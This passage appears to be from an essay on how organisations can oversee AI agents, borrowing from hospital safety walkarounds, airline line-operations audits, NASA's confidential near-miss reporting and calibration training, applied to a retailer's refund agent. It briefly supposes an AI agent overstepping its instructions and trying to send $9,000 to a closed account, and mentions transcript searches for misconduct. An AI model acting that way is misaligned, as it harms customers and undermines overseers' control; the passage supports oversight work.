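The experiment has gaps, however. Supervisors put much less emphasis on speed, but Zohar and Polachek report no production figures, so it is unclear whether output fell. The last measurements came six to eight weeks after the program, and the researchers canceled a planned one-year follow-up when the company changed owners. The published average teamwork score also starts at 0.77, which can't be right because the scale's lowest value is 1. This error doesn't affect the audits, but it is a reason to replicate the study.

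The retailer could copy the method cheaply by having someone outside the team ask a few randomly chosen reviewers each week whether their team leader last spoke to them about speed or about catching wrong refunds. Planted refunds would replace the safety audits. No company appears to have published a trial of this kind with people who oversee AI agents.

### Managers who ask about problems

A director could instead go to the reviewers and ask what is wrong. Hospitals have widely adopted such visits, and *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) tested them in a randomized experiment. Of the 24 hospitals drawn at random from a sample of 92, 20 completed the 18-month program. In each cycle, senior executives watched staff at work in one area and held an open meeting there about safety. The executives then met with the area's manager and some of its staff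 to list the problems and decide what to do about them.

The program slightly lowered nurses' ratings of whether safety and quality were improving, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale compared with ratings in similar areas of control hospitals. The hospitals would not share data on safety incidents, so the experiment can't show whether patients were any less safe.

An earlier analysis of the same program, *Going Through the Motions* (Tucker and Singer, 2010), suggests why. Staff had a lower opinion of senior managers' understanding of safety problems where the program had identified more problems, and a higher opinion where managers had acted on a larger share of them. Front-line staff usually know about the problems already, so when a manager writes down that the medication room is too small, nurses learn only that the manager now knows too. If nothing changes, the nurses can no longer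 blame the manager's ignorance. Tucker said in a Harvard School of Public Health press release that the visits can backfire if managers don't meet the expectations the visits raise.

Some areas spent their effort ranking problems. One emergency department devoted its whole safety meeting to priorities and then solved none of them. Among the 24 areas that ranked their problems, nurses' ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, but solving more of the most serious problems made no clear difference. Ratings also improved more where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of the problems.

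These last findings are weaker than the main result, because the researchers did not randomly assign how many problems each hospital found or which ones it solved. Hospitals in worse condition may have had more problems to find. The 2013 paper also seems to overstate the benefit of easy fixes. It reports that raising their share by 27 percentage points was associated with a one-point improvement, but its regression coefficient implies about 0.27 points.

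The case studies are ambiguous too. In the 2010 paper, a hospital given the pseudonym Pondview acted on 91% of its problems and still did badly, apparently because many of the "solutions" consisted of telling staff or visitors to behave differently. Randolph Regional, another hospital, acted on only 31% but bought six new monitors for its operating rooms, and did well. But if the two papers number the hospitals the same way, the 2013 paper lists a Pondview ward among the five most improved areas and Randolph's operating rooms among the five that declined most. The papers used different survey questions, and Randolph's operating rooms had started with a perfect score, which could only stay the same or fall. Even so, the contrast between the two hospitals is poor evidence for the explanation.

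Other studies of executive visits are more favorable. *High performing hospitals*, a systematic review, cites a survey of 706 hospital units in which the units with more exposure to these visits had a better safety climate. But well-run units may attract more visits. According to *A checklist for patient safety rounds at the care pathway level*, eight earlier studies found improvements in safety culture or staff perceptions, but none reported lower risks or better outcomes for patients.

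At the retailer, a director who spends a morning with the reviewers should arrive with the authority and budget to fix something that week. Customers' photos that don't load would be a good first fix, particularly if someone has already reported the problem twice. If the director collects forty more complaints before fixing the photos, reviewers could become more cynical than if the director had stayed away. There seems to be no published evaluation of such visits to people who supervise agents.

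### Observing ordinary flights

In the early 1990s, Delta Air Lines had a training course that it believed had improved teamwork in the cockpit. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2005), Delta asked researchers at the University of Texas to check, and in 1994 they observed 480 ordinary flights. This grew into the *line operations safety audit*, in which trained observers record how crews deal with hazards and mistakes on routine flights. AIN (2018), an aviation news outlet, lists many of its rules. In outline, an audit works like this:

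1. The airline and the pilots' association sponsor the audit jointly and agree that nobody will use it for discipline.
2. Observers train together so that they record the same event in the same way.
3. An observer asks to sit in the cockpit's spare seat on an ordinary flight, and the crew can refuse.
4. On a standard form, the observer records the hazards the crew faced, the errors they made and how they handled them.
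5. The forms go to a trusted party that stores the data, and experts check them for mistakes.
6. The airline chooses what to improve and tells its pilots what the audit found.

The LOSA Collaborative, which runs many of these audits, adds in *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?* that observers record no names or dates. It reports that the right to refuse greatly helps turn suspicion into trust. Airlines also don't have to share the results with the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to its *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006).

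The audits produce information that accident records can't. Werfelman (2013) reports that the Collaborative had collected more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, nearly all the flights included some crew error, and about 35% involved a deviation such as an unstable approach or the wrong speed. Crews who deliberately broke a procedure were two to three times as likely to make other errors or mishandle hazards. All of these flights had an observer in the cockpit, so unobserved crews may do worse.

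It is much less clear whether the audits have prevented accidents. Airlines adopted them voluntarily, over decades when aircraft, warning systems and training also improved. Researchers could have randomly chosen which airlines started first and compared error rates a few years later, but the audits spread without such an experiment.

For AI agents, the equivalent of observing a flight is to review randomly chosen sessions, including ones that nobody has complained about. This is easier than observing a flight because the logs already exist, and nobody can change how they behaved in a past session once it is picked for review. If the agent oversteps its instructions in 2% of sessions, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one such session, though the reviewer would still need to recognize the problem.

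AI companies already do something similar to flight observation. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after its testing incidents. But Anthropic was looking for known kinds of misconduct, whereas a flight observer records whatever happens. Neither company appears to have published evidence that such reviews reduced later misconduct.

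### Confidential reports of near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

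The FAA set up a national reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, still operates.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA reports of things that went wrong or nearly did. The form has a strip with the person's name and contact details. Experienced analysts read the report, call the person if they need more detail, and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, removes identifying details, and adds the report to a public database. This protection doesn't cover reports of accidents or crimes.

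The receipt can protect the person who files. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it usually waives the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the person has a clean recent record. This encourages reporting, but it also skews reports toward mistakes that someone else might have noticed, because the receipt is most useful for those.

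The system has a strong reputation, and it has collected well over a million reports and issued many alerts about specific hazards. But nobody can tell from the number of reports whether flying has become safer. Suppose near misses fall from 200 a year to 100, while growing trust raises the share that people report from 5% to 40%. The system would receive 40 reports instead of 10, and an outsider might conclude that flying had become more dangerous. Like the flight audits, the system wasn't introduced as part of an experiment, so its effect on accidents is unknown.

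A reviewer at a retailer might report that its AI agent tried to send $9,000 to a closed account, or that a colleague stopped a refund only because the customer's name looked familiar. The report would go to an outside body without enforcement powers, which would remove the names and warn other companies that use the same agent. The warning is the main benefit, because a fault in a widely used model could affect hundreds of companies that each see it only once.

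The nearest existing scheme may be AI Incident Sharing, which the US non-profit MITRE started in 2024. It accepts reports of AI incidents and shares anonymized data with its members. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories, so it leaves out most near misses. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the reports will go to authorities that can penalize the providers. No evaluation appears to show whether any of these arrangements makes agents safer.

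### Learning from scored predictions

Finance chiefs saw how their market forecasts turned out and still barely widened their ranges, so feedback alone isn't always enough to correct overconfidence. Weather forecasters do much better. When good forecasters give a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Frequent feedback may be the reason, as Murphy and Winkler suggested, but forecasters also have decades of records and computer models to rely on.

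*Training for Calibration* (1980), by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, provides more direct evidence from an experiment. Participants made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. A company would therefore do better to train managers with predictions about their own checks than with a general knowledge quiz.

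Most managers of AI agents lack the conditions that help forecasters learn:

| | Weather forecaster | Manager of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "30% chance of rain" | "Our review is strong" |
| Result | Everyone can see it the next day | Most missed refunds never come to light |
| Number of predictions | Hundreds a year | Few or none |
| Stability | Weather follows similar patterns every year | A new model can change the error rate overnight |
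| Reward | Employers can score accuracy | Confidence may earn more status than accuracy |

The retailer could supply most of these conditions by having managers record a prediction before each seeded test. A common way to score the predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the predicted chance that reviewers will refuse a planted refund, and o is 1 if they refuse it and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. Suppose reviewers refuse eight of 20 planted refunds. A manager who predicted 95% for each one scores 0.54, while one who predicted 40% scores 0.24. The confident manager did much worse than someone who knew nothing and always answered 50%, who would score 0.25.

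The company should track the catch rate separately from managers' Brier scores, because a manager can be well calibrated and still have almost no control. A manager who correctly predicts that reviewers will catch 5% of wrong refunds gets the same excellent score, about 0.05, as one who correctly predicts 95%.

Managers would need to make new predictions whenever the company changed the model or the refund policy. No organization appears to have published its managers' predictions about checks on its agents alongside the results.
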